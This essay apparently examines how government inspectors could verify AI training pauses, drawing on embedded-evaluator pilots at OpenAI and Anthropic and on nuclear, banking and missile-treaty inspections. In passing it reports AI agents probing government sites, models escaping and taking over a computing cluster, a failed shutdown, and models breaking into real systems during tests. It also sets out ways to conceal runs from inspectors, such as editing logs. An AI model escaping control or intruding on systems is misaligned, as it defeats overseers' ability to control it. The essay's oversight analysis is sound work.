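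Staff would need to check even the dates of a training pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after it disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's later account, the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. Perhaps some work stopped on the 20th and the rest on the 25th. Staff could settle this in a few minutes by reading the scheduler's log.

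These are the records that an inspector would want for either pause:

| Record | What a real pause would look like | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | The jobs covered by the pause end on the stated date, and no similar ones start until it is over | Whether staff relabelled a job or used a cluster with a separate log |
| Checkpoints | A paused run resumes from the last checkpoint it saved; an abandoned run saves no more | Whether someone copied a checkpoint and trained it elsewhere |
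| Chip-hour account | The freed hours reappear as idle time, service to customers or permitted research | Whether the permitted research was really different from the paused work |
| Electricity use | A drop, if the chips went idle | Almost everything, if the company gave the chips other work |
| Network traffic | Fresh weights stop going out to the chips that make the attempts | Whether small jobs continued within the normal variation |

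The chip-hour account would probably matter most. If a pause frees 20,000 chips for 14 days, the company has to explain 6.7 million chip-hours, enough for nearly 10^25 FLOP. It might well have a good explanation, since serving customers can use a lot of chips. But the inspector would have to see where else those hours were used, and a log showing only that the old job ended would not be enough.

The September incident also shows that a job can keep running after it has been ordered to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI introduced a rule requiring staff to pause a run immediately if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.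 Outsiders know this only because OpenAI published it. An inspector with access to the company's incident records could have compared the rule with what happened.

OpenAI has since rebuilt this part of its system. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) covers the move to offline training environments and the return to frontier training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the controls in more detail. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system called Control Room can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it can do this even if a researcher hasn't built an off switch into the job. If Control Room itself fails, the output of frontier models in research also stops.

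A central system like this would be very useful to an inspector because it should hold one record of which jobs had permission to run and when someone withdrew it. It seems best suited to reinforcement learning, which cannot continue without the model's output. Pretraining doesn't depend on the model's output in that way, so cutting off the output might not stop a pretraining job, and a record of the cutoff would not prove that the job had stopped. Because the training environment is now offline, the useful traffic is inside the building, and someone watching the company's internet connection would learn even less than before.

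No outsider is known to have confirmed either pause. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigations of the July breach, and the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its inquiry. The investigations and the inquiry covered how the models got out, not whether training later stopped. Press accounts of the pauses rest on OpenAI's statements. The company signed its agreements with embedded evaluators six weeks after the second pause ended.

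OpenAI may well have done exactly what it said. Its disclosure of a failed shutdown that it could probably have kept quiet counts in its favour. But some of the best evidence soon disappears. On both 25 September and 1 October, an inspector could have taken hashes of the latest checkpoints, photographed the scheduler's queue and read the power meters. An inspector who arrived in December would have to rely on whatever the company had saved.

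## How inspectors inside a company would work

An inspector who is already in the building when a training run stops can record the evidence before it disappears. The most developed plan for putting inspectors there is whole-lab inspection, described in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026). Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, designed it to let the United States and China enforce a joint slowdown in AI development, but they think a government could also introduce it quickly at home.

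### Seeing everything and operating nothing

Under the proposal, inspectors would work on site alongside laboratory and data-centre staff. They could look at the hardware, question employees, and read the company's internal messages, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry (the running record of what the chips are doing). AI agents would also read this material and flag items for a person to review.

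Choussat and Khoja expect inspector access to be easy to set up because companies already collect most of the records. They write that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and log every job to track compute use. Companies could then let inspectors in mostly by giving them permission to view these records. That seems right for job logs, since nobody can run a large cluster without them. It's less certain for keystrokes and messages, because a company that expected inspectors might decide to record less. Any inspection rule would therefore also have to require companies to keep specific records for a set period.

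The proposal compares an inspector to a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. A CISO's staff need to see activity across the whole company because an intruder could turn up anywhere. An inspector would have the same view but could not start a job, change code, delete a file or shut down a model. This limit would protect the company from an inspector's mistakes and protect the evidence, since nobody could accuse inspectors of altering logs they could only read. However, an inspector who found a forbidden training run could only report it, and someone else would need the power to stop it.

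Inspectors with a CISO's view of the company might also fail to notice problems in time. OpenAI's security staff presumably had that view in 2026, yet the agents' notes sat in a company repository for about two months before the Hugging Face breach.

### An inspection from start to finish

Choussat and Khoja don't set out a procedure. Nuclear and missile inspections suggest one that might look like this:

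| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The company's list of sites, chips, runs and models | A signed statement that inspectors can test | Drafting precise definitions |
| Baseline count | The declaration, supplier records, a physical count | An inventory of chips and sites | Data-centre engineering, accounting |
| Continuous reading | Logs, code, messages, telemetry | A running chip-hour account and a list of flagged items | Data engineering, use of AI search tools |
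| Selection | The account and the flagged items | A short list of jobs to examine | Statistics, knowledge of how training works |
| Questions to engineers | The short list, with each job's code and checkpoints | Explanations that inspectors can check | Experience of training models, interviewing |
| Resolving discrepancies | The explanations, further records, re-runs | Items closed, corrected or left open | Machine-learning engineering, investigation |
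| Report to government | Findings and open items | A statement of what inspectors confirmed, and how firmly | Clear writing, judgement about secrets |

The company with 200,000 chips would declare that its three training jobs run on 160,000 of them and that the other 40,000 serve customers and run small experiments. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on agreements between states, points out that inspectors who have a declaration only need to find a discrepancy. Without a declaration, they would have to work out what every chip was doing, which is very hard even when nobody is hiding anything. The wording of the form matters a lot, because if the form covers only "pretraining", the company can honestly leave out an enormous reinforcement-learning job.

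Suppose the baseline count then finds 206,000 chips. The extra 6,000 could supply 4.3 million chip-hours in a month, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the inspectors need to know where they came from. They also need to count smaller sites, because Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors could not repeat a full count every week. Harack and colleagues consider even one detailed inspection of a data centre a substantial task, and would reserve physical checks for the initial inventory, machines the operator has opened for maintenance, sites that inspectors ask to see, and random spot checks.

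Continuous reading of a company's messages would involve far more material than people can get through. If 5,000 employees each send 100 messages per working day, that makes about 10 million a month. Suppose 20 of those messages refer to a hidden run, and an AI agent flags 18 of them along with one in every thousand harmless messages. The inspectors would then receive about 10,000 items, nearly all of them innocent. Ten inspectors who each review 20 items a day would get through 4,000 in a month and could expect to see about seven of the 18.

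Seven messages might be enough, but only if the inspector reading them recognises what one of them is about. An outsider wouldn't know what a message asking whether the Friday job is still on the old cluster refers to. The search would probably work better if inspectors started with chip-hours not covered by the account, then looked for messages from the people who were using those chips.

Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors search using either the company's own agents or outside agents that the inspectors trust. The company's agents are a poor choice, since the company trains and runs them. Inspectors could at least test an agent on a sample of records containing planted violations and count how many it finds. Logs could also be false without any employee having lied. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the unreleased OpenAI models in the July incident took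 over one of the company's computing clusters. After a takeover like that, inspectors would want to compare the cluster's logs with records from outside it, such as electricity readings.

Inspectors would review the largest jobs and a random sample of the rest. Choussat and Khoja suggest checking whether the jobs that use the most compute are capabilities research, meaning work intended to make models more capable. This is harder to judge than whether a job is training. Teaching a model to find bugs in software could be safety work, product development or capabilities research, depending on who describes it.

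In an interview, the inspector might ask the engineer who submitted a job why it needed 3,000 chips, what it produced and who used the result. To hold up, a false answer has to be consistent with the code, the checkpoints and what colleagues say. But the inspector has to know enough about training to notice when an answer is odd, and people with that knowledge are expensive to hire. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers on frontier work may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

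Most discrepancies would have ordinary explanations. The company might produce a delivery note for the 6,000 extra chips and power readings that show the racks were off until the last week of the month. The inspectors would then add about 1 million chip-hours to the account instead of 4.3 million and close the item. If the company had no explanation, the inspectors could ask for a site visit or re-run part of a job. The process would need a deadline and someone to settle disagreements, or unresolved items would accumulate.

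Inspectors can report much less to the government than they have seen. Harack and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a human assessor in a sealed facility sends out only one bit per judgement, compliant or not. Officials who want to know what is in training would need somewhat more, such as the number of runs, the approximate compute of each and the amount of compute left unexplained. They would not need the code or anyone's messages. Embedded evaluators have a different audience. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Anthropic has pledged to let them publish key findings without its editorial control.

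### Documents, visits and permanent presence

A government could ask for less than whole-lab inspection, such as documents or supervised visits by its staff. The 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts an auditor's sources into structural information (policies and organisation charts), procedural information (internal reports and control designs), operational information (interviews and incident records) and technical information (logs, code and infrastructure). An official can get plenty of structural and procedural information by requesting documents. Logs and interviews are much more useful when the inspector, rather than the company, chooses which logs to open and whom to question.

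| Claim | Documents on request | Supervised visits | Permanent presence with read access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared run has the stated size | Shows only whether the papers agree | Yes, for runs the visitors examine | Yes, throughout the run |
| A run stopped on the stated date | Weak evidence, from log extracts | Yes, if someone visits at the time | Yes |
| The declared chips did nothing else | No | Only for the periods the visitors check | Largely, apart from unexplained chip-hours |
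| The company has no other chips | Only as far as supplier records show | Only at the sites they visit | Better leads, but no proof |

Suppose the company is using its 40,000 spare chips for a secret ten-week run. An official who requests the scheduler log might receive an edited copy. The edit would be risky for the company, but the official would have no direct way to spot it.

If inspectors made four surprise visits at random times during the year, there would be about a 57% chance that at least one fell within those ten weeks. If the company had a week's notice, it could halt the run and fill the chips with customer traffic before the inspectors arrived. They could still find the run afterwards in the original logs if they could choose which logs to open. The right to choose logs would probably help them more than a few extra visits.

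If inspectors are always on site, the company can't prepare for an inspection. It would have to deceive people who see the job queue every day and know what a normal week looks like.

A cheaper arrangement might provide much of the benefit. The company could send the government a hash of its scheduler log every night, and inspectors could compare the log with the hashes during unannounced visits. Inspectors could then detect any changes made to the log after it was hashed. The company could still make false entries before sending the hash, but it would have to plan the deception in advance.

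### Is it "largely trivial" to find a forbidden run?

Choussat and Khoja write that monitoring for disallowed training runs "may be largely trivial" with human inspectors. They compare an unapproved run to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing.

A company would probably struggle to hide a large pretraining run at a site under inspection. The run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and dozens of people would know about it. To conceal it, staff working down the corridor from the inspectors would have to falsify the job queue, the checkpoints and the chip-hour account every day.

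The comparison works less well for reinforcement learning. A controller can recognise a take-off at a glance, but an inspector needs skill and time to tell a reinforcement-learning job from customer traffic.

Choussat and Khoja also want inspectors to enforce much more detailed rules than a ban on large training runs. Inspectors would limit how far post-training (the training that follows pretraining) may improve a model, approve only some subjects for training, and restrict how long AI agents can do research on their own. Uppsala University explains why this is difficult by comparing it with chemical weapons inspection. An inspector looking for the nerve agent sarin has to determine whether it is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and two competent inspectors could disagree after reading the same training code.

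Harack and colleagues are more cautious about relying on people. They would not base a high-stakes agreement on interviews and whistleblower programmes alone. A state can keep the people who know about a violation away from inspectors, employ only loyal staff, or threaten their families.

An American company has fewer of these options. Its engineers can resign, talk to journalists or join a competitor, and the company cannot threaten their families without committing a serious crime. Harack and colleagues accept that a right to interview people across an organisation could provide fairly high certainty when less is at stake. A domestic inspection seems closer to that case, though a company that believed it was about to build a decisive technology might take much bigger risks.

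### The security cost of letting inspectors in

Anything that helps an inspector check a company's statements may also reveal something the company has good reason to protect. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his regime's security apparatus and so help foreign powers attack him. His obstruction was therefore poor evidence that he had weapons. Similarly, a company that refuses to open a repository may be hiding a training run or protecting the method that keeps it ahead of its competitors.

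The size of the tradeoff depends on what inspectors look at. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about visits to data centres, where a person walking around would see little beyond the layout, the equipment and how it is connected. Whole-lab inspectors would also read code and messages, which contain the valuable secrets. Read-only access stops them from changing files, but not from photographing the screen or remembering what they read. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can wipe a human assessor's memory.

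Outsiders have leaked models before. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* describes the January 2024 leak of a model with 70 billion weights from the French company Mistral. Mistral had reportedly shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it. Inspectors can avoid that danger by never holding the weights, since hashes are enough to match a checkpoint to a run.

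Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking something serious through carelessness, bribery or coercion. The chance that at least one of 30 inspectors would do so in a given year is about 14%. At the same rate, 3,000 employees with access would produce about 15 serious leaks a year, so the inspectors would increase the expected number by only 1%.

This comparison somewhat understates the risk from inspectors. Most employees know their own part of the work well, while an inspector could read material from across the company. Someone who inspects several companies might also unintentionally pass a method from one to another. The inspectors' notes would put in one place information that a spy would otherwise have to gather from hundreds of people. Security clearances should reduce the risk per person, but they don't address these differences.

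Microsoft and Huawei have let government officials examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled premises. An AI company could similarly give inspectors terminals with no outside connection, record every file they open and check what they take out of the room. Harack and colleagues also suggest that assessors might have to avoid jobs with governments and leading AI companies for some years afterwards. That would protect secrets, but few good engineers would accept it.

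A better compromise may be to open records in stages. Inspectors can build the chip-hour account from logs and telemetry without reading any code. They could then read the code for the jobs they select, perhaps 500 out of 50,000, and search messages only if a discrepancy remains. They would be less likely to come across a secret project in an unrelated conversation, but most of the company's research and most of its employees' messages would stay private.

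### Extending inspection to China

Choussat and Khoja ultimately want American inspectors in Chinese laboratories and Chinese inspectors in American ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict training. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

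Choussat and Khoja argue that both countries would have reasons to accept inspections. AI systems that escape control or help terrorists would be dangerous wherever they came from, so each government would want to know that the other was being careful. Hiding a big project would be hard if auditors compared chip makers' sales with the chips at declared sites. If one side refused inspection, the other could respond with export controls or sabotage. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

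The biggest change from a domestic inspection is the greater risk that the inspector would pass on a company's secrets. An American inspector who comes across a clever training method at an American company has a duty to keep it confidential, but a Chinese government inspector would have a strong reason to take it back to China, as would an American inspector in China to bring one back to the United States.

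Arms-control negotiators dealt with this by restricting what inspectors could see. Harack and colleagues describe inspections in which inspectors measured or weighed an object instead of looking at it directly, or saw it only under a cover. The inspection rules for the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons ran to 500 pages. Reading a code repository reveals more than counting warheads does, because it is more like receiving the blueprints.

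Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. It finds that inspectors from international institutions received broader access, covering whole areas, while inspectors from the opposing party tended to get detailed access to particular items. Letting a rival inspect a whole lab would therefore give it the broad access that states have usually reserved for international institutions.

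Choussat and Khoja respond that companies have few secrets left to protect. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks, so a rival will get the secrets anyway. Harack and colleagues agree in principle that an inspection would do no harm if intelligence agencies had already learned everything it might expose. But they don't expect espionage to be that reliable, or equally successful on both sides. A company that has lost some of its methods still has a lot to lose by revealing the rest.

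The US government still acts as though there are secrets to protect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Under an order like that, a Chinese inspector could not use the models, let alone read the code behind them.

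Military projects are another obstacle. In the LessWrong comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that classified sites would be closed to inspectors. The reply was that governments can keep track of large numbers of chips, and that refusing access would justify sabotage. This might deter a country from hiding a project, but it falls far short of confirming what the chips are doing. The threat of sabotage also makes a dispute over inspection much more dangerous than any between Washington and an American company.

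Between rival countries, verification equipment that reveals very little may be more realistic than inspectors who read everything. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that keeps confidential data inside the facility and discloses only information the parties have agreed on in advance. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to build and test verification technology at home, and to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Domestic inspections could help with this, because inspectors who had spent a year at American companies would know which kinds of records had exposed false statements. Negotiators could then ask China for only those kinds of records.

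The United States and China have not got that far. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). By 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoiding an arms-control-style deal.

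## What embedded evaluators and resident inspectors have achieved

The closest thing to a trial of inspection at an AI company is the work of the private evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Governments do have decades of experience with full-time inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and missile factories, and the results are mixed.

### OpenAI's four pilots

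Outside testers used to work at a distance. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms under which they signed non-disclosure agreements and needed the company's written approval before publishing. METR (2026) reported that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The company had informally agreed to check only for secrets, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, METR told readers not to treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

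The agreements that OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* bring testers into the building. Each of the four organisations has its own question:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
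| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

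Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, the largest such commitment whose size is public. That is 24 person-months, about as much time as two resident inspectors spend at a nuclear plant in a year.

Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude.

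The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. If an engineer mentioned a large job on a second cluster, for example, Apollo could look for the job in the records it is allowed to see. If those records didn't cover the second cluster, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, the public could learn only that it had declined to confirm something. A government inspector could treat the same remark as a lead and ask for the second cluster's logs.

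Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. The nonprofit's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. It will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board could learn about a model unknown to the public and quite possibly to the government.

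METR has fairly deep access to one run and can set its own priorities within it, but it would need a list of all the other runs to check that this one is the largest. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. None of the four has the job of confirming what OpenAI is training.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for a security hole, but it would be a poor fit for a report on which training runs are under way, since the report could be out of date before anyone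 read it.

Critics consider the November terms much narrower than the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that OpenAI must approve which employees Apollo speaks to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

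OpenAI says assessors have deep access where it matters most. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that they get access to some of the most sensitive models and tools OpenAI's researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

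The critics seem right about the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Still, the pilots go well beyond the 2025 terms, and the right to publish a refusal gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

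### Whether employees feel free to talk

On 9 October, after the promise and before the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

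Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, which could happen while they are talking to an evaluator about safety. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Someone who has watched the evaluators' main contact lose his job would think carefully before volunteering anything to the next evaluator. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators, according to NPR.

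An inspector would have the same problem, because interviews are a good way to find an undeclared run only if employees believe they can answer honestly. An inspection rule would therefore need to specify what staff may tell an inspector without asking a manager, and what happens to a manager who punishes them for it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto publication, but it can require redactions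 in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's first review that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came from an older arrangement and was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker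 than outsiders would have guessed.

Even modest access changed what the reviewers believed. With more access, METR also questioned one of Anthropic's judgements. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

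That review was part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger project on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers get METR's judgement and a description of what is missing, but they cannot retrace the reasoning. These redactions are one of the better arguments for government inspectors, because officials with security clearances could read the evidence without publishing it.

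Preparing records for an outsider can also turn up problems that a company has missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. Similarly, a company that had to give inspectors a complete list of its clusters might well discover one that its safety staff had overlooked.

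On 4 December EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. This claim has not yet had a similar check, but people who can see the same job queue as employees could probably tell whether it is true.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Inspectors in another industry, nuclear power, have had real employee-like access for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, began stationing resident inspectors at them in the late 1970s. Its long-standing policy has been to keep at least two inspectors at each site, and to let each stay no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. With a little over 50 sites in operation, this requires more than 100 inspectors.

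Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.70) require a nuclear plant's owner to give resident inspectors office space and immediate, unfettered access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Nobody at the plant may announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. Another rule (10 CFR 50.7) forbids owners from punishing workers who take safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An inspector can therefore walk into the control room at three in the morning, read the company's log of faults and ask any operator about it.

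Resident inspectors check whether the company operates and maintains the plant as its licence requires. They watch tests, walk through the equipment rooms and follow up on problems the company has recorded. Specialist teams visit to inspect areas such as fire protection or metal fatigue, which a resident with general training might not know well.

The best-known failure of this system was discovered in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked tube in the reactor's lid, and the acid had slowly eaten away the steel. Workers repairing the tube found a cavity about the size of a pineapple that went through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel liner less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

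There had been plenty of signs. Photographs from a refuelling stop in April 2000 show rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. Inside the building, air filters kept clogging with rust and boric acid. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the case in 2004 and found that NRC inspectors knew of some signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise how serious they were. The commission also considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it had less reason to look for problems.

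Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, made things worse. By the autumn of 2001 cracks had appeared at similar plants, and the NRC wanted the riskiest ones to shut down for an examination by the end of the year. FirstEnergy argued for more time, and the NRC let Davis-Besse run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded later that year that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the reactor lid.

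Two inspectors with almost unlimited access had worked near the cavity for years without finding it. It was discovered through a specific examination that the NRC had demanded because of trouble at other plants. An inspector at an AI company would likewise need specific tests, such as re-running part of a job, and a way to learn what had gone wrong at other companies.

### Bank examiners and capture

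Large American banks also have government examiners who work on their premises all year. They check whether each bank can measure its risks and hold enough capital against them. Their work is closer to inspecting an AI company, because they mostly look at computer records, a bank can change its position in an afternoon, and bankers earn a lot more than examiners.

JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses of 2012 show how a bank can get a large position past its examiners. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan, a company with roughly 260,000 employees. In January 2012 the bank told them it planned to shrink a portfolio of credit derivatives (bets on whether companies would pay their debts). Over the next three months traders tripled it, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The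 portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The bank had left the portfolio's results out of some routine reports, and the examiners didn't pursue the missing data. Other reports they did receive showed traders breaking the bank's own risk limits. The examiners began to press the bank only after newspapers wrote about the trades in April. An AI company might similarly tell inspectors that it was winding down a training run, and even 65 on-site inspectors would be little help if none of them checked the following month whether it had done so.

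A more common worry is capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the company does. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report describes examiners who deferred to the banks and a culture that discouraged disagreement. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

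Carmen Segarra's case made the problem public. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and fired her seven months later. She said her managers had pressed her to soften a finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

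Interviews and one disputed dismissal can't show how common capture is, but *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) offers a better test. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so both rate the same banks. Federal examiners were about twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. Ratings evidently depend on whom the examiners work for, perhaps because state examiners are closer to local banks, worry more about local jobs or differ in skill. In another 2014 paper on the revolving door in banking regulation, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found little sign that examiners went easy on banks in exchange for jobs. More examiners left for the industry when enforcement was strict, perhaps because banks then paid more for their knowledge.

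Regulators have responded by rotating examiners and by barring senior ones for a year from taking jobs at banks they have recently overseen. Both measures would carry over to AI companies, but inspectors on short tours would spend much of their time learning. A bank examiner's knowledge of accounting stays useful for a long time, while an AI company's engineers might replace half of its training system within six months. An alternating schedule like the one for state banks might work better, with two teams that answer to different bosses taking turns checking the same chip-hour account.

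Examiners can also identify problems correctly and still achieve little. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Monitors at missile factories

The narrowest of these inspection systems was arguably the most successful. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States needed to know that the Soviets were not secretly building more SS-20s, the most important of the banned Soviet missiles.

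The difficulty was a factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside. The treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 monitors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. Soviet monitors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

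The Americans watched the factory's fence and gates but did not go inside, and they measured any vehicle leaving that was big enough to carry a banned missile. They could look inside a small number of missile canisters each year, and from 1990 they used a large X-ray machine to check the rest. The machine showed only part of each missile, so the Soviets could keep the rest of the design secret. Even so, the two sides disagreed in March 1990 over how to operate it, and the factory sent out some missiles unscanned before they settled the dispute.

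The monitors reported no SS-20s leaving Votkinsk. Their task suited inspection unusually well because they were looking for one kind of heavy object that had to leave through a gate, and they did not have to judge what the factory's engineers intended.

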